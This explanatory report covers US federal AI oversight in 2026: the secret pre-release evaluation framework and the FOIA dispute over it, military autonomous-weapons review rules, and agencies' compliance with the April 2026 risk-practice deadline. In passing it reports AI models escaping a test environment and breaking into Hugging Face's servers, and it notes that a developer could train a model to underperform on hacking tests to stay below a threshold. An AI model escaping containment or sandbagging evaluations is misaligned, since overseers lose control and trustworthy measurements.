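It's also debatable how voluntary the program is. According to *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on threats to democratic government, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on June 12 that led to the worldwide suspension of public access to two of the company's models within ninety minutes. The department relied on an export-control power it had never used to control access to an AI model, and it lifted the controls on June 30. Other developers may well have decided it was wiser to cooperate. The episode also gives agencies a practical reason to plan for losing a commercial model at short notice.

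### The refusal to release the framework

Axios reported in August that the White House planned to give details of the framework only to participating companies. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10. Protect Democracy had requested the framework from four agencies on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records but exempts certain kinds. The group sued on September 1.

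The government first responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- the identity of the trusted partners
- the terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities
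- the legal authority for both programs

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group. In an October 30 letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the letter and the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

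| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | Protection for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

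The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. It suggests that the early-access process is already in use, because the 28 messages date from June 25 to September 17 and concern partners cleared for access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

### How much needs to be secret?

The government mainly argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. The case for keeping the test questions secret is strong, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test to stay below the threshold. Foreign spies who wanted early access to a powerful model could also use a list of trusted partners to choose their targets.

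Protect Democracy wants the rules for taking part and the criteria for choosing partners, not the benchmarks or thresholds, and it argues that these rules and criteria are not classified. In August a White House official reportedly said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the remark is hard to reconcile with the government's later use of that exemption for the framework. Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

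Some objections to the secrecy concern fairness. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a history of pressuring companies and retaliating against AI developers that restrict the use of their technology. If the criteria for trusted partners are secret, an excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security check or lost the administration's favor. Protect Democracy adds that Congress can't oversee the program without seeing its terms, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify.

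Secrecy may also make the tests worse. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and two outside research groups published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators can't know whether the federal framework tests for this kind of failure. If it doesn't, nobody outside the program can tell the government about the gap.

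A government that wants to reuse its tests has more to protect than a company describing an attack that is over. But the framework is only seven pages long, and the White House could release the rules on who may take part and how the government chooses partners, while blacking out anything that would help someone cheat on the tests.

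## What rules cover military and intelligence systems?

M-25-21 doesn't cover most of the AI in weapons, intelligence work and classified computer systems. The Department of Defense, which recent presidential orders call the Department of War, has stricter rules for autonomous weapons than OMB has for civilian AI. The public rules for other military and intelligence uses are much vaguer.

### What M-25-21 leaves out

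M-25-21 excludes AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) describes national security systems as the government's most sensitive computer systems, which process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The legal definition includes equipment built into weapons but generally leaves out routine business systems, such as payroll. Civilian agencies can have national security systems too, so an AI tool that the FBI runs on a classified network is probably exempt.

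Vought exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices but encouraged them to comply anyway. He also exempted those agencies and the Department of Defense from the AI inventory.

| Where the agency uses AI | Minimum practices | AI inventory |
|---|---|---|
| In a national security system, at any agency | Not covered | Agencies may omit it |
| Elsewhere in an intelligence agency | Encouraged | Exempt |
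| Elsewhere in the Department of Defense | Required for high-impact uses | Exempt |

Some intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, belong to the Department of Defense, and the second row applies to them.

M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "agency" that includes the military departments, so its minimum practices normally apply if the Army uses AI to screen applicants for civilian jobs or a military hospital uses it to rank emergency patients. The department must also publish summaries of its waivers and determinations, as far as law and policy allow. But without an inventory, the public can't look up which tools the department uses.

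### The end of the 2024 memorandum

President Biden issued a separate memorandum on AI in national security in October 2024. In a companion framework, his administration banned some uses and required risk assessments, testing and yearly inventories for other high-impact ones.

Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He told agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He didn't say how reliable it has to be. Instead, he ordered several further documents:

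- **By early September:** an update of the directive on autonomous weapons, a classified annex, and a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy should be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate.
- **By early October:** standard methods for testing national security AI. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to submit these to the White House for review.

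It isn't clear whether officials met these deadlines. The old framework ended immediately, but its replacement wasn't due for three months, so agencies had only their own policies to follow in the meantime.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could make test results more reliable. A civilian hospital that tests a commercial model may have no such protection against later updates.

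The intelligence agencies' best-known public rules are the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, from 2020. These call for AI that is lawful, objective and secure, among other things, but they don't set error limits or require particular tests. NSPM-11 requires the agencies to make their policies consistent with it and to review them every year.

### Approval of autonomous weapons

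The most detailed public rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
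|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Undersecretary for policy, undersecretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Undersecretary for policy, undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows enough of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its procedures and its training allow enough of it |
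| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards and a monitoring program are in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

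The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define the phrase. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the text doesn't require an operator to be in the loop. However, a defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

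Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed even the requirement for human judgment. The 2023 directive itself seems to have survived, since Trump ordered an update to it five months later. The update was due around September 3, but the department does not appear to have published it. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules*, by military ethics and law commentators Wood and Hamilton (2026), still relied on the 2023 directive.

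### Which weapons skip the senior review

Four groups of weapons don't need the approvals in the table:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels in a similar way
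- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches would fall into the second group. Such weapons still need testing and a legal review.

The first exemption is the hardest to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. Some drones could also carry out a whole attack alone, but their users require a person to approve the target. Dropping that requirement could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to its software.

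The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. Software that recommends targets to an officer may therefore fall outside it, although a wrong recommendation can be as deadly as a faulty weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations.

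The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to announce it. But the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing and legal review that other sections require.

### What the tests and legal reviews involve

Engineers first check whether a weapon's hardware and software work as designed. The weapon then undergoes operational testing in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. For weapons that use AI, testers must look for unexpected behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. After later changes, testers must check that the safety features still work.

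The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. M-25-21 has no equivalent for civilian AI. The directive doesn't give numbers for these thresholds, and describes the aim as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission.

Even successful tests can leave a good deal of doubt. Suppose a drone that hunts tanks completes 300 realistic trials without attacking the wrong vehicle. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean about 20 wrong targets in 2,000 wartime attacks. If engineers then retrain the drone's model on new images, the old trials are only indirect evidence about the new version.

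Troops benefit when engineers retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton consider this the central difficulty with AI weapons. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development. This would probably catch some problems sooner. But the companies would decide when to seek the advice, so the military would still need people who had no part in the design to make the final check.

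According to Wood and Hamilton, the US military has reviewed new weapons under the law of war since 1974. Lawyers ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully, for example whether they can direct it at soldiers and not civilians. A favorable answer doesn't make every later attack lawful, because that also depends on the target and the circumstances. This legal review is stricter than anything in M-25-21, which doesn't require a written legal opinion.

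### The Pentagon's testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest the Pentagon has to an independent tester. Congress created the office in 1983, outside the organizations that develop and buy weapons. The armed services usually run the tests themselves, but for major programs the director approves the plans in advance and judges whether the testing was rigorous enough. The director also decides what further tests a weapon needs after a change. In December 2024, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

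The office has since lost much of its capacity. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, because a review had found redundant work there. The administration then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

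A smaller office can examine fewer plans and send fewer people to watch the tests, while the number of AI systems is growing. But these cuts don't prove that the services test AI less than before.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, completed in June 2026, would write the senior review into law and have the office ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

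### What the public and Congress can see

The public can read Directive 3000.09 but learns almost nothing about how the department applies it. Horowitz told FedScoop in *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full review in its first ten years, before the 2023 revision. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or that the exemptions covered every proposal.

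Later in 2023, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the revised process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that they were still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from the department that it hadn't.

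The Defense Department must notify the congressional defense committees of changes to its directive on autonomous weapons. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, it must also report regularly to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The department's testing office sends Congress an annual report and publishes an unclassified version. These requirements mostly concern weapons and large programs, so they may not cover a chatbot that helps an intelligence analyst summarize intercepted messages.

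In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks (Gallego 2026).

### The October 2026 request

On October 29, 2026, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a closed briefing on President Trump's use of AI chatbots. As the ranking members, or senior minority-party members, of the Judiciary and Oversight committees, they can request a briefing but can't compel one on their own.

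*Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter from two House members that is mainly about records and security. They asked how the White House keeps the president's prompts and the chatbots' answers, which vendors it uses, who has access to the data, and whether there had been any incidents. They cited reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro.

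Raskin and Garcia also mentioned two military incidents as examples of AI misuse. In one, a US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed 123 children. In the other, the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified, which they said could have started a war with China. Their letter doesn't establish that AI caused the school strike. They wrote that "if" the military had acted on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans had a right to know.

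They asked for the briefing by November 11. It isn't clear whether the White House replied. The public rules also don't clearly require anyone to test a chatbot before a president consults it about a military operation. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and M-25-21 excludes national security systems.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Agencies have a strong reason to keep detailed test results secret. If testers find that a targeting model mistakes tanks for trucks when a certain kind of net covers the tanks, an enemy who reads the report can use those nets. Even a list of test conditions could help an enemy guess where a weapon is weak.

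The government also has reason to keep decisions within the chain of command, since somebody must be responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people, and an outside reviewer doesn't command the troops. NSPM-11 makes military leaders, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI, as Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

A commander can be fully responsible for a strike without knowing the error rate of the software that suggested it. The officials who approve an autonomous weapon all work under the same defense secretary, who may be eager to field it. Secrecy also removes checks that sometimes work for civilian AI, such as a lawsuit by someone whose grant an agency canceled. Vendors are a poor substitute for these checks because they have commercial interests and because NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with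 companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

Outside checkers, such as auditors and committee staff with security clearances, can read classified test reports and question the people who wrote them without having to publish what they find. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons to be transparent, but publishing detailed results would be risky. The department could more safely publish how many weapons it reviewed each year, how many it rejected and how often it waived the review.

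## Did agencies carry out the required checks by the April 2026 deadline?

Some agencies said they did. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop the use safely. Veterans Affairs, which has by far the most high-impact AI, reported that it had complied. Justice and Homeland Security, which have the next most, had published no update by the deadline. Homeland Security posted one in July, but Justice still hadn't as of August.

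Agencies report these checks in their AI inventories. Most published their 2025 inventories starting in late January 2026, and OMB told them to update the entries to reflect the April deadline. The form has nine questions about risk for each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, such as "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" In another, agencies select the steps they took to get feedback. Agencies answer only one question, on the AI's potential impacts, in their own words.

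### What agencies reported in April

FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Veterans Affairs, which had the largest task, answered all nine questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", so it no longer had to answer the questions for them. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop uses that don't comply, so the department followed the rule only if staff stopped using those four tools and it didn't just change the labels. According to Air Force Times, the department says every high-impact system must complete an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before use.

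The rules may cover more than the 90 uses. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, a June 2026 report by VA's inspector general, also treats clinical work with general AI chat tools as high-impact. The inspector general found that the department had failed to acknowledge how much its clinicians used these tools in patient care, U.S. Medicine reported.

The Department of Labor also reported full compliance and said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply. It lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

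NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But the agency recorded in its inventory that it was still developing a way to monitor the system and had not completed an independent review. M-25-21 requires both, so by its own record NASA had not complied.

The State Department had put some of the practices in place for two high-impact uses but gave no information about appeals for either. M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", so the omission doesn't prove a violation, but the department could have written that appeals did not apply. It retired a third high-impact use, which had been a pilot.

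The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was still confirming the status of its AI uses when the deadline passed. In the inventory it posted the following week, its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page lists another revision on May 4, a month after the deadline.

The General Services Administration's inventory doesn't sort uses by risk, so readers can't tell whether the deadline applied to any of them. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses.

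The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings said that was no excuse because officials had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

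The table below combines these reports with later ones. The counts of high-impact uses come from AI Analytics' tally of OMB's government-wide file and include planned, pilot and retired uses. Labor's figure comes from its own list.

| Agency | High-impact uses | What its record showed about testing, assessment and review |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | Answers filled in for 90 deployed uses in April |
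| Justice | 114 | No update by August; in January the FBI had completed none of the practices for its nine deployed uses |
| Homeland Security | 55 | No update in April; answers generally filled in by July |
| Energy | 29 | No deployed uses left to report on after two lost the high-impact label |
| State | 3 | Some practices in place for two uses in April |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | No update in April |
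| EPA | 2 | One deployed use incomplete in April |
| NASA | 1 | Independent review not completed in April |
| Labor | 1 | All practices in place, according to the department |

It isn't clear whether Health and Human Services, Commerce or Transportation posted an update after April, or whether Justice did after August.

### The answers across the government

AI Analytics also counted the answers for all 445 high-impact uses in OMB's file.

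| Check | Done | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The last column makes the agencies' results look worse than they were, because many high-impact uses were plans, pilots or retired systems, and agencies didn't have to answer the questions for those. Among the 127 uses with any answer about testing, agencies had finished the tests for 45, or about 35%. "In progress" is a reasonable answer for a planned system, but for a deployed one it means staff were relying on the AI before the agency had finished testing it.

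The file also seems to omit the April answers from Veterans Affairs. If that department had tested all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, its count alone would be twice the table's total. OMB last updated the file on April 14, according to Government Executive (2026), days after some agencies revised their own lists.

Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information. That figure includes entries missing only one answer, and it may not reflect the same late updates because Brookings published it on April 15. The figure is good evidence that the government's central record was incomplete in mid-April, but weaker evidence of how many systems agencies had tested.

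### New labels and few waivers

An agency that had not finished the checks could stop the use, waive some of the required practices, or decide that the use wasn't high-impact after all. Agencies seem to have reclassified uses this way much more often than they granted waivers.

The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These were the department's only deployed high-impact uses, so it had none left that required the checks. EPA also removed the label from a records management system.

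The timing is suspicious, but the new labels may well be right. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, and the laboratory may have been too cautious at first. However, M-25-21 applies to how AI is used, and an entry named after a product like Copilot reveals little about whether any employee uses it to screen job applicants.

Other entries seem to lack a high-impact label they should have. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) lists several sensitive projects without the label. Energy is testing AI that would control nuclear reactors and respond on its own to possible safety incidents. Veterans Affairs is developing a tool that would listen to calls to its crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide. Neither agency would have to answer the risk questions yet, because neither tool is in full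 use. But if the crisis-line tool goes into use without the label, Veterans Affairs won't have to test it under M-25-21, even though OMB presumes that medical risk assessment is high-impact.

Brookings looked for signs of wider relabeling by matching more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously marked as affecting rights or safety, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at Justice, among them tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label. These figures suggest that agencies did not relabel their riskier systems wholesale when the rules changed. However, Brookings could match only entries that had kept the same name, and because it compared yearly inventories,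 it may have missed changes around the April deadline.

FedScoop found very few waivers. One was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had also labeled the tool as not high-impact, and if that label is correct, the tool didn't need a waiver. The waiver is also odd because independent review takes only a colleague's time, so it is probably one of the easier practices to carry out.

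Agencies that can justify a determination have little reason to seek a waiver, because a determination excuses a use from every practice. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security also used no waivers under the 2024 rules, when OMB gave it short extensions for five uses. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their methods.

### Homeland Security's January inventory

Homeland Security listed 238 AI uses in January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Of these, 86 were current or planned uses in law enforcement, and the department labeled 35 of those high-impact. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) accounted for more than half of the 238 uses.

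FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) sorted the department's active uses by label:

- 51 high-impact
- 108 not high-impact
- 46 presumed high-impact but determined not to be

The department had less than 7% of the government's AI uses but roughly 40% of its 110 determinations. The department's work partly explains this, because OMB presumes that many law enforcement and immigration uses are high-impact. But the department found that nearly as many active uses were not high-impact as were.

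In most of these cases, the department reasoned that the AI only supported a human decision. For example, ICE's ELITE tool extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records to help officers find people. The department wrote that ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and weren't a principal basis for any action.

The department used similar reasoning for surveillance towers made by the defense company Anduril. The towers scan the border, assess whether an object is likely to be a person and alert agents. The department said they weren't high-impact because the AI only signals when it detects something it was trained to recognize. Froude (2026) objects in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

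Froude's objection is strong if agents respond to most alerts without checking them, but weaker if an operator looks at the image first and dismisses many of them. The department could help settle this by publishing how often operators dismiss alerts, but OMB's form has no place for that figure. Froude also argues that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. That may be true, but OMB's definition requires more than influence. If influence were enough, almost every AI-assisted decision would be high-impact.

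Some systems that had the label were already in use without the required checks. In January, ICE began using a résumé screening tool that scores candidates with OpenAI's GPT-4. The agency was still working on the tool's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring. It also had not finished the impact assessment for Mobile Fortify, its face recognition app, which officers had used since May 2025.

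### Homeland Security's July update

In July, more than three months after the deadline, the Department of Homeland Security posted a revised inventory dated June 12. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had generally filled in the risk answers for its more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop identified individual changes but didn't count how many of those answers indicated a completed check.

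| Change | Uses |
|---|---|
| High-impact label removed | CBP's "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" and a visa database, the "Consular Consolidated Database" |
| High-impact label added | "Answer Engine", an airport screening tool |
| Moved back to pilot | ICE's tool for capturing and analyzing license plates |
| Retired, high-impact | ICE's "Hurricane Score", ICE's résumé screening tool, and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water |
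| Retired, not high-impact | A CBP tool for developing software |
| Newly listed as deployed | ICE's real-time translation tool |
| Deleted | "AskTSA", which sorted and summarized customers' questions to the airport security agency |

At least six high-impact uses lost that label, became pilots or were retired. The total may be higher, because FedScoop reported "a few" downgrades but named only two.

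Retiring a system can be the right response to the deadline. ICE had used Hurricane Score since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped ICE as intended. The résumé tool was in use for about six months at most.

The downgrades are harder to defend. CBP gave no reason for downgrading its traveler tool, and it erased the risk answers it had previously filled in. Unless it explained the change elsewhere, CBP seems to have broken the rule that agencies must publish their reasons for a determination. The department explained the visa database's downgrade by describing the database as an advanced search function, although officers use its face recognition to look for fraud.

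ICE's license plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and ICE had marked all the required practices for it as in progress. ICE then relabeled the tool a pilot and removed those answers. Only pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the practices, and ICE didn't explain how the tool's use had become more limited.

The new entry for the translation tool exposed an error in the January inventory. ICE had used the tool since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed, so the department didn't have to answer the risk questions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the new entry a good disclosure, because the department named the vendor, the risks and the steps it had taken to reduce them. He also said the public had learned a year late that ICE was using the tool in immigration interviews.

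The department deleted its entry for AskTSA without explanation, though the assistant had been in use since December 2024. OMB wants agencies to list a discontinued use as retired for one more year before removing it. The deletion may be legitimate, since AskTSA sorts messages and summarizes text, tasks that resemble the everyday uses agencies can report in bulk.

Anex-Ries asked what had happened to the high-impact systems between April and July. The department may have finished the checks on time and published the answers late, or it may have kept using systems that it should have stopped. The inventory can't show which, because OMB asks agencies when they began each use but not when they did any test or review.

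### A wider power to waive

In September 2026 Homeland Security gave its Chief AI Officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Bowman's objection that the officer can grant waivers with no time limit, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff.

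Waivers under the new power must be consistent with "law, regulation, and government-wide policy". M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to follow its procedure before excusing a use from the minimum practices. The department's own extra rules are easier to waive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects the officer to explain away any conflict with other policies.

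In September ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract that may soon test the surveillance ban. The services would let ICE monitor a million people. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the new policy.

### What a "yes" means

Even a complete inventory shows little about whether a system works. An agency can answer "yes" to the testing question after trying the AI on 50 cases or 50,000, whatever the error rate. The fraud tool from the earlier example, which was wrong about 85% of the claims it flagged, would get the same "yes" as a much better one.

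Most of the written descriptions don't help much either. Sanders and Schneier found that they are typically a single sentence and rarely longer than a paragraph. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs described in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate AI uses, but gave less detail in 2025. Friedler accepted that the department might still be taking the same precautions without publishing them.

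### What audits of the inventories found

In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories it examined were incomplete or inaccurate. Two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Two months later, GAO published a more detailed review of the Department of Homeland Security. The department had listed two AI uses for cybersecurity, one of which turned out not to be AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them but didn't check whether they described AI.

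GAO then examined the other tool, which detects personal information in reports about cyber threats. It compared the department's management of the tool with 11 practices from its own audit framework. The department had fully followed four and partly followed five. It hadn't documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable, as the other two practices required, and an ordinary inventory entry wouldn't have shown either gap.

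The department acted on all eight of GAO's recommendations. By January 2025 it was tracking the tool's rate of false detections, and each of its branches had someone responsible for the accuracy of its inventory entries. GAO got these improvements by examining one tool in depth, which it can't do for every government use of AI.

The department's inventory problems went beyond cybersecurity. According to Nextgov, the department's inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system.

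GAO reviewed the inventory again in February 2026 and found that the January version contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The finding did not cover whether the systems produced accurate results. It is modest reassurance, because in the January version the department said it had not finished some checks.

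*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) was much more critical. It concluded that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, it argued that the public can't use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. This is compatible with GAO's finding, since an agency can fill in every field and still leave readers unable to tell whether a tool works.

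### The FBI's unlisted uses

The FBI listed 50 AI uses in January 2026. In August its Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses and that some would count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

The FBI may have approved many of the 89 extra systems after January, so the difference doesn't prove that it hid them. A spokesperson said that additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. OMB encourages agencies to update their lists during the year but generally doesn't require it, so even an accurate public list can be badly out of date within months.

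The inventory's accuracy is also in doubt. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported that all three uses clearly labeled as face recognition had start dates in 2025, despite earlier reports that the FBI had used the technology for years. Anex-Ries said that the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, had failed for a second year to report anything about how it manages AI risks.

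The FBI may have run the tests despite the missing answers. Noyes said that an internal board reviews every use and handles testing in various environments. But the Justice Department had published nothing to confirm this for the nine deployed high-impact uses it disclosed in January.

### The audit of the Small Business Administration

An agency that has no way of finding its high-impact AI can appear to have none, as the Small Business Administration shows. The agency published no AI inventories for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses that officials said were "not close to full implementation". It labeled none of them high-impact, so it had nothing to fix by the April deadline. GAO recommended that the agency establish procedures for meeting the inventory requirements.

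In September the agency's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general also cited the fraud detection pilot, which the agency had left off its list and managers insisted was not high-impact. FedScoop links the pilot to a $300,000 contract signed in January with the data analysis company Palantir. In July the agency announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir on fraud in pandemic relief programs.

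The tool was a pilot, so it might have been exempt from the minimum practices whatever its label, but the agency still had to list it. Because the agency didn't, outsiders couldn't ask whether the pilot was limited enough to qualify for the exemption.

The inspector general made six recommendations:

- complete the AI governance board's charter and convene the board
- finish and publish an AI strategy and a compliance plan
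- create a process for updating policies on IT, data, privacy and cybersecurity
- adopt a policy on generative AI, with safeguards
- collect all AI uses across the agency and update the inventory at least once a year
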